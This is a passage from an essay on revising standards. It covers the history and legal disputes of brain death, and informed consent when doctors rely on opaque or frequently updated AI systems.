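3. Does the changed standard still do its job?

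## Brain death: a concept changed because of a machine

Doctors and lawmakers have already changed one basic standard, the definition of death, because of a machine. Until the middle of the twentieth century, a person whose brain stopped working soon stopped breathing, and the heart then failed for lack of oxygen. If the heart stopped first, the brain died within minutes. Doctors could therefore treat a stopped heart as proof of death without asking which organ mattered more. The mechanical ventilator, which pushes air into the lungs of patients who can't breathe, made it possible for the heart to keep beating after the brain had permanently stopped working. By the 1960s hospitals had patients in this condition, and doctors and families were unsure whether they were alive.

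Medicine's concept of brain death is now a standard precedent for people who want to revise other concepts. *Reengineering the Concept of Emergency Care*, for example, cites it to show that doctors can redesign a concept when the old one no longer fits what their machines make possible. The redesign also had flaws, which have become clear over almost sixty years of argument.

### What the Harvard committee proposed

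Henry Beecher, an anaesthesiologist, led the Harvard Medical School committee that published *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968). French doctors had already described the condition in 1959 as *coma dépassé*, a state beyond coma. The committee added the claim that patients in this state were dead.

Doctors could make the diagnosis at the bedside. The patient would not respond even to intense pain, would have no reflexes, and would not try to breathe when doctors turned off the ventilator for three minutes. A flat electroencephalogram, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, would confirm the result. Doctors would first rule out a very low body temperature and drugs such as barbiturates, which can produce the same signs, and would repeat the tests at least 24 hours later.

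The committee gave two reasons for the change. Patients who would never recover were a burden on their families and on hospitals, and they occupied beds that others needed. "Obsolete criteria" for death could also lead to controversy when surgeons wanted organs for transplants. Neither reason is evidence that the patients were dead. The committee also argued that an organ which can never function again is dead for all practical purposes, but that shows only that the brain is dead. It offered little support for the further claim that the person is dead, beyond remarking that people used to think of the heart as the body's central organ.

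The committee advised doctors to declare the patient dead under the new criterion before turning off the ventilator. Otherwise, it explained, they would be turning off the ventilator of someone whom the law still regarded as alive. The physical act is the same in either order, but it might count as killing if doctors have not yet declared the patient dead.

### How the proposal became law

The committee hoped that legislatures would not have to act, because American courts treated death as a question of fact for doctors. But the courts also had their own view of when a person was dead. In 1958 the Supreme Court of Arkansas held that a person who is breathing is not dead, and dismissed a claim that a woman who lay in a coma for 17 days after a car crash had died at the same instant as her husband.

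*Defining Death Anew* (Clinton, 2025) recounts the case that first tested the new idea. In May 1968 surgeons in Virginia took the heart and kidneys of Bruce Tucker, a Black man with a severe brain injury, about twenty hours after he reached the hospital. His family, who had not consented, sued for wrongful death. The doctors won in 1972 on the ground that Tucker was already dead when the surgeons operated, because his brain had stopped functioning.

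By then Kansas had passed the first brain death statute, in 1970, at the request of a transplant programme. It gave two definitions of death, one for the heart and lungs and one for the brain, and it mentioned transplantation. The legal scholars Alexander Capron and Leon Kass objected that this suggested one kind of death for organ donors and another for everyone else. Other states passed laws with different wording, so by 1980 the same patient could in principle be legally dead in one state and alive in another.

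The Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law for the states to copy, appeared in August 1980. It counts a person as dead after the irreversible loss of circulation and breathing, or after "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". A presidential commission, with Capron as its executive director, made the case for the act in July 1981. The act is now law in 37 states. The commission avoided saying what death is because it feared that taking a philosophical position would reduce support for the act. The neurologist James Bernat and two colleagues thought this was a mistake. They proposed a law under which all death is the death of the brain and a stopped heart is evidence of it. The commission thought this was an unnecessary break with tradition.

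### The rules stayed and the patients moved

Several rules depend on whether a patient is dead. Doctors may stop treating a dead person, surgeons may take vital organs only from the dead (the dead donor rule), and homicide law protects only the living. The new criterion did not change the wording of these rules, but it reclassified a group of patients from living to dead. Surgeons could now remove these patients' beating hearts, and hospitals could free their beds, without anyone having to defend an exception to the rule against killing.

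The alternative was to change the rules for treating living patients. In 1976 the *Quinlan* case established that someone acting for a patient could refuse life-sustaining treatment. Hospitals could then turn off a ventilator without claiming that the patient had died, so the committee's argument about beds and burdens lost much of its force within eight years. Its argument about organs still applied because the dead donor rule required donors to be dead before surgeons removed their vital organs.

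But under *Quinlan* the person acting for the patient decides, whereas a declaration of brain death lets the doctors decide. Beecher's committee wanted doctors to decide, calling it "unsound and undesirable to force the family to make the decision". This spared families a terrible choice but also took away their power to refuse.

### A new distinction and an overstatement

People gained some knowledge from the new term, because a reader who sees that a patient died "by neurological criteria" learns that the heart may still have been beating. They would not learn this from "dead" alone. But under the act a brain-dead patient is simply dead, and a relative who hears only that word will naturally infer that the heart has stopped. The new term prevents this mistake only where people use it. So Hopster and Löhr aren't quite right to argue that it kept the old terms clear because people could go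 on using "dead" and "alive" as before.

The word "all" in the American act causes a more serious loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death*, the standard examination tests responsiveness and the brainstem, the lower part of the brain that controls breathing, but not every brain function. In many patients who meet the criteria, the hypothalamus, a small region that helps control hormones, still regulates the release of vasopressin, which the body needs to keep its internal state stable. The National Catholic Bioethics Center puts the share at roughly half, as a critic of current practice reports in National Catholic Register's *When Dead Doesn’t Mean Dead* (2024). If the act is read literally, a doctor who declares these patients dead under it certifies something false.

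Defenders reply that "all functions" means all clinically important ones, or that the remaining hormone release is "activity" and not a function of the organism. Critics answer that regulating hormones is a function of the organism because it helps keep the organism going. The American Academy of Neurology's 2023 guideline requires evidence that the "brain as a whole" has permanently stopped working, a weaker condition than the act's "entire brain". In the terms used for consent, American doctors have lowered the standard while the statute has stayed the same. British doctors avoid this mismatch because their criterion, in use since the 1970s, centres on the brainstem, which the tests do check.

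People also disagree about why losing the brain should count as death at all. The presidential commission argued that the brain integrates the body's organs into a single living organism. The neurologist Alan Shewmon pointed out that brain-dead bodies on ventilators can heal wounds and fight infections, and that a few have grown or carried a pregnancy. Some defenders of brain death deny that these processes are integrative in the relevant sense. Others compare brain death to decapitation. If machines kept a headless body going, they say, few people would think the person had survived. This comparison is persuasive, but arguably because we care about the mind. That would support the philosopher Robert Veatch's more radical view, which no country's law accepts, that people die when they permanently lose consciousness, even if they still breathe unaided.

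Truog and Miller, in *Changing the Conversation About Brain Death*, accept that brain-dead patients are not dead under any plausible biological definition, but want the law to keep treating them as dead. They compare "legally dead" with "legally blind", a status whose boundary need not match a biological one. This would answer Simion's worry about epistemic loss, since Simion allows people to redefine social things such as money for practical reasons. But "legally blind" misleads few people because the word "legally" is part of the phrase. Doctors would have to be equally open with families, and some families would then ask why the law should treat a living relative as dead.

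### What the new concept settled

Hopster and Löhr describe the ventilator case as a conceptual gap that doctors filled with the concept of brain death and its ethical rules. They count this as adaptation rather than improvement, since nobody had needed a term for such patients before the ventilator. This fits the doctors' experience fairly well, because the concept gave them a test they could apply and a legal basis for withdrawing treatment and taking organs.

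Halsband (2025), in *Disruptive technologies, engineered concepts, and normative guidance*, argues that philosophers often overstate what an engineered concept can do. Doctors and relatives in the 1960s were unsure how to describe the patients and how to treat them, and a new word can remove the first uncertainty without removing the second. Halsband argues that an engineered concept can guide action only if people connect it with the moral considerations behind the old one. They do this through reflective equilibrium, comparing their general principles with their judgments about particular cases and revising either until the two fit together. *Re-engineering contested concepts* likewise treats reflective equilibrium as a way of revising concepts as well as justifying beliefs.

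In the debates of the 1970s, Veatch held that death is the loss of consciousness, which implies that a patient who breathes unaided but will never wake is a corpse. The philosopher Richard Roelofs found this implausible, since a frog plainly survives the loss of its higher brain. Veatch thought it wrong to treat a corpse as a living human, and Elizabeth Linehan replied that treating a living human as a corpse is worse. Anyone who accepts these replies has to modify the principle or explain away the judgments behind them. The commission of 1981 chose not to go far down what it called "arcane philosophical paths". Most states could accept the resulting act, but it left these conflicts unresolved.

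Halsband's diagnosis seems right, but the remedy may achieve less than hoped. A person who starts by believing that a beating heart means life can reach a stable equilibrium in which brain death is not death. The method would show families and hospitals where they disagree, but the hospital would still have to decide what to do.

Courts have dealt with that disagreement for years. California doctors declared a girl named Jahi McMath dead in 2013, and New Jersey doctors declared her dead again in 2018, this time because her circulation had stopped. The commission had wanted to prevent such cases. The bioethicist John Lantos writes on his blog that families who challenge a diagnosis usually win, because judges give in and let the ventilator keep running.

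In 2026 the parents of Annelise Camp, a two-year-old who had nearly drowned in a hotel pool, objected to the brain-death test itself. WTOP News' *A Houston drowning tests whether Texas law gives the right to deny* (2026) explains that hospitals usually tell relatives about the test but don't need their permission. The Camps said the test was against their religion, and a judge temporarily barred the hospital from performing it. Of 36 facilities the hospital asked to take her, 35 refused and the last wanted the test done first. Her parents eventually found a hospital in Louisiana. She died that summer in Texas after doctors removed her breathing tubes, according to AP's *A 2-year-old at the center of a Texas brain-death dispute* (2026). A state legislator now wants to let families contest the test. David Magnus, a Stanford bioethicist, warns that without the diagnosis Texas would run short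 of intensive-care beds and donated organs, the same two reasons Beecher's committee gave in 1968.

The Uniform Law Commission, the body responsible for the act, began trying to revise it in 2020, but its drafters could not agree and paused the work indefinitely in 2023. In Britain, the medical royal colleges' 2025 code treats death as a loss of brain function, with lost circulation as one way to establish it, much as Bernat had proposed for the United States.

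The American act doesn't say how its two criteria for death relate, and this now matters in the operating theatre. After a family withdraws treatment and the patient's heart stops, doctors usually wait about five minutes and declare death. They call the loss of circulation irreversible because circulation won't restart by itself and nobody will restart it. In a newer procedure, normothermic regional perfusion, surgeons restart circulation with a pump to preserve the organs, and they clamp the vessels to the head to keep blood from the brain. Critics say that this undoes the condition on which the doctors declared death. Stein's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* describes a transplant surgeon, Claire Morgan, who reports signs of life in cases where blood reached the brain. On November 6, 2026 the US transplant network approved its first national policy on the procedure,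 effective December 6, which calls on surgeons to cut the clamped vessels as well so that any leaking blood drains away. Morgan doubts that this adds much protection, and critics say most surgeons already do it. The policy also doesn't settle whether a donor whose circulation has resumed is dead because the heart stopped, because the brain has stopped functioning, or because the surgeon blocked blood flow to the brain.

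### Who wrote the definition

The reformers extended "dead" to cover new patients, but they also gave those patients' condition a name and a set of tests. The name and tests are relevant to later attempts to change consent, explanation and oversight because they let critics identify the patients concerned and measure what the tests miss. If hospitals had simply started recording these patients as dead, Shewmon would have had much more trouble finding his evidence.

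Some of the people who gained from the change helped to write it. Ten of the Harvard committee's thirteen members were doctors, among them the transplant surgeon Joseph Murray. The others were a lawyer, a historian of science and a theologian, and none appears to have represented patients' families. The committee advised that doctors who declare a patient dead should take no part in transplanting that patient's organs, to avoid "any appearance of self-interest", but it did not apply the same rule to its own membership. That doesn't make brain death a bad concept, and people who needed organs gained far more from it than the surgeons did. But the families who had most to lose had no say in the definition, and some families now contest it in individual cases.

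## Consent to treatment guided by a model nobody can explain

In 1972, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that doctors alone could not decide what patients should be told before an operation. In *Canterbury v Spence*, a surgeon had operated on the spine of a nineteen-year-old without telling him that about one such operation in a hundred causes paralysis. The patient still walked on crutches years later. His mother testified that the surgeon had called the operation no more serious than any other.

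Most American courts then judged whether a doctor had disclosed enough by what other doctors usually told patients. The Washington court thought this let the profession define a right that belongs to patients. Its test required doctors to disclose material risks, meaning those that a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider significant when deciding about the treatment. The court did not require "full" disclosure, because no doctor can discuss every remote risk.

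Britain's Supreme Court adopted nearly the same test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9 to 10 per cent chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her doctor did not tell her about the risk, and testified that most women who knew of it would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and the lack of oxygen caused a severe injury. The judges held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would care about it, or if the doctor knows or ought to know that this particular patient would. Percentages alone can't determine whether a risk is material, and doctors don't meet the duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or by collecting a signature.

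Neither judgment mentions software or requires doctors to describe how they reached a diagnosis. But both tests require the doctor to tell the woman whose lung spot got a high score from the scan program that the biopsy needle sometimes collapses a lung, and that she could wait three months and have another scan. To explain that choice honestly, the doctor has to say that the case for a biopsy now rests on the program's score, because her radiologist would have waited. If the radiologist had independently wanted a biopsy, the tests would give the doctor much less reason to mention the program.

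Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a harder case, in which a doctor recommends removing a cancerous prostate instead of monitoring it. She explains the operation and its side effects at length but doesn't say that an AI system's analysis led her to the recommendation. Cohen thinks American doctrine might require disclosure in special cases, such as when a hospital uses the software to cut costs rather than to improve care, though even this is uncertain. Cohen also asks whether a doctor who overrules the system has to say so. Under the materiality test, the answer seems to depend on how reliable the system is, since a reasonable patient would want to know that a reliable system had recommended something else.

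American courts have decided few cases on this question. The law professor Sara Gerke said in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) that consent doctrine doesn't necessarily require doctors to disclose AI in most cases. The rules on damages also discourage lawsuits. Under *Canterbury v Spence*, a patient wins only if the undisclosed risk occurs and a prudent person who knew of it would have refused the treatment. If the woman's lung collapses, she would probably lose even if nobody had mentioned the program, because her doctor did disclose that risk.

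### Consent without knowing the mechanism

Many writers think current standards of consent are adequate for opaque AI, because consent never required patients to know how a treatment works. Doctors prescribe paracetamol, the diabetes drug metformin and many antidepressants without fully knowing how they work, and patients who hear about the benefits and side effects can still consent. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviews 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable and finds them divided. It concludes that explainability is not necessary, provided a clinician stays in charge of the decision.

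Blackman and Veerapen also draw comparisons with idiopathic illnesses, whose causes nobody knows, and diagnoses of exclusion, which doctors reach by ruling out everything else. Hardly anyone argues that people with such diagnoses can't consent to treatment. They cite an estimate that up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one symptom.

These examples show that patients can consent without knowing a mechanism. But an opaque model hides the grounds for its recommendation. A psychiatrist may not know how lithium works but can say why this patient should take it. Chan (2023) gives this reply in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, noting that a doctor would reconsider lithium for a patient whose age or ethnicity was rare in the trials. A doctor who diagnoses by exclusion can also list the tests that ruled out the alternatives. Blackman and Veerapen respond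 that a doctor can compare a patient with the people in a model's training data too. This is true if the maker publishes the data's make-up, and it answers part of Chan's objection.

A blood test is a better comparison for an opaque model than lithium is. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, point out that doctors know the general chemistry behind laboratory tests but can't explain any individual result. Patients routinely accept treatment based on these results, so the existing standard doesn't require an explanation of each one, as long as somebody knows how reliable it is.

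Blackman and Veerapen also offer a dilemma. If the doctor has other evidence, she can use it to explain her recommendation, even though the model is opaque. If she has none, an explanation of the model's output wouldn't help, because she couldn't judge whether the output was right. The second claim is too strong. Amann and colleagues describe a model from Mount Sinai hospital in New York that seemed good at identifying high-risk patients from their X-rays but did badly elsewhere. It had learned to recognise the X-ray machine that the hospital used for intensive-care patients. If an explanation had shown this, even a doctor with no opinion of her own about the X-ray could have seen that the make of the machine was a bad reason to call someone ill.

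### Weighing a probability

A patient who has to weigh a probability may need to know what it is based on. Onitiu, whom Blackman and Veerapen quote, argues that doctor and patient should both understand which features most influenced the model's output, and worries that a probability the patient can't question becomes a prescription. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* similarly warns of a return to paternalism, in which patients must take a recommendation on trust.

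Suppose 100 patients get the same score as the woman with the spot on her lung, and 60 of them have cancer, so a stated probability of 60 per cent is right on average. Of the 80 whose lungs are otherwise clear, 56 have cancer, but of the 20 with old scars from pneumonia, only 4 do. If the woman has such scars, her chance of cancer is about 20 per cent, and she might well prefer to wait. If her doctor had known that the program was reacting to scar tissue, he could have warned her.

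She could also have learned of the risk from a table of the program's results for patients with scars, which a hospital can draw up without looking inside the network. This weakens the argument for explaining features, but the argument still holds for some patients. A hospital can break down results by age, scanner or scarring, but it will never have enough patients to cover every combination. For a patient with an unusual combination, knowing the features may be the only way to tell that the average doesn't apply. This only works if the explanation is true, and a post hoc explanation may not be. If nobody can give a true explanation, the doctor can still tell the patient that nobody has tested the program on people like them.

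Amann and colleagues go further, arguing that the law already requires doctors to explain the underlying process to the patient, as they explain the principles and risks of an MRI scan. They think doctors can't do this for an opaque system but can at least describe its inputs, its outputs and how it learned from examples. Neither *Canterbury v Spence* nor *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* requires this much, since both concern risks and alternatives. Explaining how networks learn from examples would also do little to help the woman, who wants to know how often high scores are false alarms.

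She may also need to know which outcomes the program is set up to prioritise. IBM's Watson for Oncology ranked cancer treatments by how long they were likely to extend life, although some patients care more about quality of life. A program that reads scans has a threshold that sets the balance between missed cancers and needless biopsies, and she might have chosen a different one. Her doctor can tell her all this without knowing why the program gave her a high score.

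### Saying nothing about the program

Hatherley (2025) argues in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning systems to patients?* that doctors have no duty to tell patients when they use AI, and that not doing so does not wrong the patient. The argument covers only programs that support a doctor's decision and stay fixed after approval, not those that go on learning.

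Kiener (2021) argues that doctors must sometimes warn patients about the risks of medical AI, including cyberattacks, systematic bias and mismatches between a program's assumptions and the patient's circumstances. Hatherley replies that attackers who feed altered images to medical AI mostly want to defraud insurers, and that simple detectors catch nearly all such images. Doctors also don't warn patients about their own biases. If a program is unreliable, the hospital should fix it or stop using it instead of asking patients to accept the danger.

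Another argument is that patients have a right to refuse AI, which they can't exercise unless they know it is being used. Hatherley thinks this right is too broad, because it rests on reasonable worries about how medical AI will change society, and patients have had reasonable worries about many practices they can't refuse. The right would also require hospitals to keep a second set of equipment without AI.

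The argument from materiality, which is the closest to the courts' test, is that many patients would decide differently if they knew about the AI. Hatherley answers that in a homophobic society many patients might decide differently if they knew their doctor was gay, and nobody thinks doctors must disclose this. Hatherley is right that patients' reactions can't settle what doctors owe them, but the program's false-alarm rate bears on whether the biopsy will find cancer, and the doctor's sexuality does not. Hatherley also follows Cohen in comparing a program to a half-remembered lecture or a medical journal, which doctors draw on without telling patients.

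That comparison holds if doctors treat the program as one source among several, and they often may not. Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, cite a study in which radiologists read mammograms with AI support. When the program suggested the wrong category, accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to below 20 per cent among inexperienced readers, and to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. Hatherley, by contrast, cites evidence that experts tend to distrust algorithms. Some doctors may rely on the program too much and others too little, so a hospital would have to find out how its own staff behave.

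If the woman's biopsy depends on a score nobody can check, telling her so would at least let her ask for a second opinion. Hatherley would say that the fault lies in giving the score so large a role, and that disclosure would not correct it. That may be right, but she still needs protection while the score has that role.

Not telling patients about the program does little to undermine their consent if the doctor could defend the recommendation without it. If she couldn't, her silence leads patients to infer, wrongly, that she based her advice on evidence she could assess. Patients who don't know about the program also can't connect a bad outcome with it. Nor can they benefit from the part of the British test that protects a particular patient's concerns, since they have no occasion to object to the program. Saying nothing is therefore consistent with the existing standard when the program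 made no real difference to the advice, but weakens it when the program changed the advice, because patients then lack material information.

### Telling patients in proportion

A second proposal ties disclosure to how much the program matters. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) presents a framework by Michelle Mello and colleagues, who note that doctors don't usually discuss automatic heart-trace readers or risk calculators with patients, although these affect treatment. Patients seem to regard AI differently. In recent American surveys, 60 per cent of adults said they would be uncomfortable if their doctor relied on AI, and 63 per cent said it was "very true" that they would want to know about its use. Mello and colleagues still advise against disclosing every tool because this could overwhelm patients and erode their trust, as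 the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care* reports.

Not wanting to overwhelm patients is a better reason for telling them less than wanting to keep them comfortable. The judges in Nadine Montgomery's case in Britain warned against overwhelming patients, but her doctor had not told her about a risk because the doctor expected patients to choose differently if they knew. A hospital that hides its use of software to keep patients comfortable is doing something similar.

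Santangelo and colleagues recommend that doctors disclose the use of AI when it meaningfully influences a diagnosis, a prognosis, the choice of treatment or counselling. Doctors would then tell the patient what the system is for, how its role relates to their own, what its main limits are, who supervises it and what the alternatives are. This applies the courts' test to a new kind of information, so it doesn't weaken consent. It changes little else, because "informed" still means that the patient knows what matters to the decision.

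The danger is that hospitals will decide by custom which programs are too minor to mention, so that professional habit again determines what patients hear, as it did before 1972. A workable test might be whether the advice would have been different without the program. A hospital could find out by recording the radiologist's opinion before showing her the score. It should also note in the file every program staff used, including those they chose not to mention, because otherwise nobody could later check whether those choices were sound.

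### A notice of ninety seconds

*Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a layered notice that takes 60 to 90 seconds. The doctor first says in one sentence that an AI system will assist and that a human remains responsible. The patient then gets a 30-second "fact label" that explains in plain language what the system is used for, its main limits and any groups for whom it works less well, with a link to more detail. Next the doctor asks the patient to say in their own words what the AI adds and where it falls short. Patients can choose a human-only review without penalty, and the record includes the model's version.

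The wording on the label matters because patients can misread an accuracy figure. Li and colleagues suggest telling patients that a system is 97 per cent accurate overall but may be less reliable for people over 75. Suppose 1,000 people have a scan, 20 of them have cancer, and the program is right 97 per cent of the time for both the sick and the healthy. It will flag about 19 of the 20 people with cancer and about 29 of the 980 healthy people, so only about 40 per cent of the people it flags (19 of 48) have cancer. A patient who hears "97 per cent accurate" after a positive result may well think she has a 97 per cent chance of having cancer.

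The notice leaves a better record of what patients understood, but it could also mislead. The patient answers questions about the software, so she could get them all right and still not know that the needle can collapse her lung. The statement "A human remains responsible" may also suggest that somebody checked the score, when the radiologist could only accept or reject it. The option of a human-only review helps her only if she knows whether humans do better or worse without the software.

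Li and colleagues set a target of at least 80 per cent comprehension for each clinic, which would allow up to one patient in five to misunderstand. The notice strengthens consent if doctors go back to those patients and explain again, but a clinic that treats everyone as informed once it reaches 80 per cent weakens the standard, because it accepts a group average in place of each patient's understanding.

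Li and colleagues proposed the notice but did not test it on patients. Reaching 80 per cent would not show that the notice works, because patients might do as well after an ordinary conversation. A hospital could test it by giving the notice to a random half of its patients and asking all of them the same questions, including what the treatment's main risk is and what the alternative is. With 200 patients in each half, it could measure the difference to within about ten percentage points. If the patients who got the notice knew more about the software but less about the treatment, the conversation would have been better without the notice.

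More radically, *Can AI Respect Patient Autonomy?* proposes changing the standard openly. It defends a revised version called "AI Adapted Informed Consent", which doesn't depend on making the models more transparent. The paper's main premise is that a model's opacity doesn't necessarily deprive patients of the kind of information consent requires. If that is right, doctors could obtain informed consent in the old sense, and the new name may be unnecessary.

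### What statutes require

Legislators have mostly required that patients be told when AI is involved. Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers patients who interact directly with an AI system, as Santangelo and colleagues explain. It would apply to a chatbot that asks about symptoms, but not to a program that reads the woman's scan and reports to her doctor. Italy went further with Article 7 of its Law 132 of 2025, which requires disclosure whenever AI is used in a patient's care. The AI Act's wider requirements for medical devices that contain AI don't apply until August 2028.

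Disclosure laws in American states differ in scope. Texas's Senate Bill 1188, which took effect in September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. California's Assembly Bill 3030, which took effect in January 2025, covers AI-generated messages about a patient's health unless a licensed clinician has read them first. Neither law would require the woman's doctor to tell her how often high scores are false alarms.

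Rules like these are easy to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a sentence appears on a form. They add to the courts' test without replacing it, so they don't in themselves weaken consent, but they could in practice if hospitals came to treat the sentence as all they have to tell patients. "We use AI" might make the woman curious or worried, but it gives her no information to weigh in deciding whether to consent.

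### What consent cannot excuse

In *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) raise a deeper objection to relying on disclosure. Consent can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible, such as cutting someone open for surgery. Hospitals may therefore be tempted to seek consent for things that consent can't make permissible. A patient can't assess whether a program is supported by enough evidence, and her agreement doesn't supply that evidence. The hospital owes her safe and effective tools whether or not she consents.

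Spector-Bagdady and London contrast two tools. A patient can choose whether to talk to a mental health chatbot before booking a therapist, so consent protects a real choice. An alert in the hospital's records that warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, runs for everyone, and usually neither patient nor doctor can opt out. In this it resembles the rules for sterilising an operating theatre, which patients aren't asked to approve individually. Listing such tools on an admission form produces consent in name only, because the patient's sole alternative is to go elsewhere. Both tools need sufficient evidence before the hospital uses them, and it makes sense to ask which of them requires consent only after that evidence exists.

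Disclosure still matters. Cohen, whom Spector-Bagdady and London quote, thinks the legal duty to disclose is probably strongest when the doctor lacks good grounds to believe the program's recommendation. Spector-Bagdady and London accept that a reasonable patient would want to know this, but they argue that a doctor with good reason to think the program faulty shouldn't use it, even if the patient consents. Research is an exception because patients there agree to unproven tools, but a review board judges the evidence and the risks before anyone asks for their consent.

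Hatherley also worries that hospitals and developers will use disclosure to avoid blame. But secrecy can protect them too, since patients are unlikely to complain about a program they never hear about. The better safeguard is to establish in advance that signing an AI notice does not waive any claim about the tool's quality.

Suppose the woman's hospital has never tested its scan program on its own patients. It could add a warning to the consent form, and she would have to decide whether an untested score justifies a needle in her chest. Or it could run the program for some months without letting doctors act on the scores, and compare them with what later happened to the patients. If the program turns out to be good, some patients might miss an early diagnosis during that time. But the hospital could then tell later patients the program's false-alarm rate.

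## Consent to systems whose future behaviour is unknown

A hospital can't test a version of its scan program that doesn't exist yet. People who sign up for an online service usually accept every later version of the model that runs it. Many also let the company train new models on their data, for uses nobody has thought of yet.

Suppose a man keeps a voice diary on his phone. He talks for a few minutes each evening, and an app turns his words and tone into a mood score from 0 to 100. If the score is below 40, the app displays advice to see a doctor. Under the terms he accepted, the company may change the app at any time and use his recordings to develop new products.

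### The same recording with a different score

Companies have good reasons to update their models. Hatherley (2025) explains in *A moving target in AI-assisted decisionmaking* that a model loses accuracy when the data it receives no longer resemble the data it learned from. This can happen when a hospital changes its record-keeping software, or when a celebrity's diagnosis leads many people to seek a test. Retraining the model on newer data can restore its accuracy, but it can also make the model worse for some groups. Even the order in which the model receives the data can substantially change the result.

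Hatherley uses "update opacity" for cases in which expert users can't explain why an updated model gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. For example, a doctor enters three facts about a patient and gets a diagnosis. After an update, she enters the same facts for a second patient, who is the same in every relevant respect, and gets a different diagnosis. She can't assume the newer diagnosis is right. She already had to weigh the model's diagnosis against her own, and now she also has to weigh it against the model's earlier one.

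The man with the diary may not know there is anything to weigh. In March one of his recordings scored 55. The company then retrained the model without telling anybody, and the same recording would now score 35. He has no reason to play it again, so he never finds out. He sees that his new entries score about 20 points lower than those from March and concludes that he is getting worse.

The update may still be an improvement. Suppose the company tests both versions on 1,000 recordings that clinicians have correctly classified as low or not low, and the old version gets 900 right and the new one 920. The new version could have corrected 60 of the old version's 100 errors while making 40 new ones. The two versions would then disagree on 100 recordings, and the new one would be right on only 60 of them. If the company told the man only that accuracy had risen from 90 to 92 per cent, he would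 trust his changed result far too much. The 60 per cent figure is more useful to him because it covers only the results that changed, as his did.

People do adjust to updates. Hatherley cites Bansal and colleagues (2019), who found that an update disrupted people's sense of when to rely on a system. Their joint accuracy with the system dropped sharply and then recovered. The man would probably take longer to adjust, because he rarely learns whether a score was right.

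Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, extend the concept to other changes, such as a new threshold or a redesigned screen. Users may not know why a system changed because nobody recorded the reason, because the record is in documents they never see, or because they can't understand it. Announcing every update would overwhelm users, announcing none would leave them relying on a system that had changed without their knowledge, and stopping updates would let the model become outdated. Ferrario and Hatherley therefore propose that makers inform users when a change passes a threshold that matters to those users. The diary company could do this quite precisely by running each new version on every user's stored recordings before release and writing to the people whose results would change category.

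The EU's AI Act doesn't fully solve the problem. It requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", roughly a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that many smaller updates also change how people should interpret a system's output.

### Agreeing to what nobody can know

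A notice sent after a company has built an update can't inform users when they sign up. Steinberg (2024), in *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent*, calls this the problem of radical ignorance. Some AI can change how it works, so nobody can know at the moment of consent what future behaviour they are agreeing to. Steinberg concludes that informed consent to such AI is impossible. But people are just as ignorant in some other settings where their consent seems good enough. Steinberg explains this by arguing that consent can be valid without being perfectly informed if institutions protect people's autonomy.

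Employment is a plausible example of valid consent to an unknown future. Someone who takes a job can't know what her manager will ask of her in three years. Her agreement still counts, partly because the law limits her hours, a tribunal can hear her complaints and she can resign. Without those protections, the same agreement would give her manager almost unlimited power over her working life.

It is less clear that ignorance of the future makes informed consent impossible. Nobody knows the rare side effects of a drug in its first trial, but volunteers can know that those effects are unknown. Keren and Lev (2022), in *Informed Consent, Error and Suspending Ignorance*, argue that false beliefs often undermine valid consent, whereas merely having no belief on a matter does not. If the man assumes that the app will always score him in the same way, he has a false belief. A plain sentence at sign-up,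 saying that the app will change in ways nobody can predict, would be enough to correct it and leave him only ignorant of what the changes will be.

That sentence would not make every agreement valid. A person can knowingly accept "whatever we decide later", and most of us would still hesitate to hold him to it. The remaining problem is the company's power over him, which more information wouldn't reduce, so Steinberg is right to look to institutions here.

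Chomanski and Lauwaert (2023) argue in *Online consent* that critics worry too much about people who agree to terms they haven't read. They reason that if patients may refuse an operation that would help them, patients may also refuse to hear medical information, and internet users may refuse to read a privacy policy. Reading every policy could also cost more than $780 billion in lost work, according to an estimate now well over a decade old.

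This argument works for information that somebody could have had. The man can decline to read about what the app collects today, but he can't decline to learn what the 2029 version will do, because nobody could tell him. He might reasonably choose not to receive update notices, and the company could let him turn them off.

Taylor argues in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* that ignorance does not make a decision less autonomous but can undermine consent, which has stricter requirements for knowledge. If so, there is reason to doubt the institutional approach, because an institution could fully protect the man's autonomy while his consent remained defective. A defender of Steinberg's view could reply that the knowledge a person needs depends on what could go wrong without it. A passenger needs to know less about the driver of a licensed taxi than about a stranger who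 offers a lift. This reply seems right when the stakes are moderate, but it makes the validity of consent depend on whether the protections are real.

### Five conditions and a diary app

Employment law, research ethics and data protection suggest what such protections would have to include:

1. The institution sets limits on later uses when people sign up, and can't widen them with an update.
2. Somebody independent reviews important changes before they affect anyone.
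3. The institution tells people about changes that affect how far they should rely on the system, early enough for them to act.
4. People can leave without losing anything they need, and leaving stops further use of their data.
5. People can claim compensation for harm, and don't waive that right by accepting the terms.

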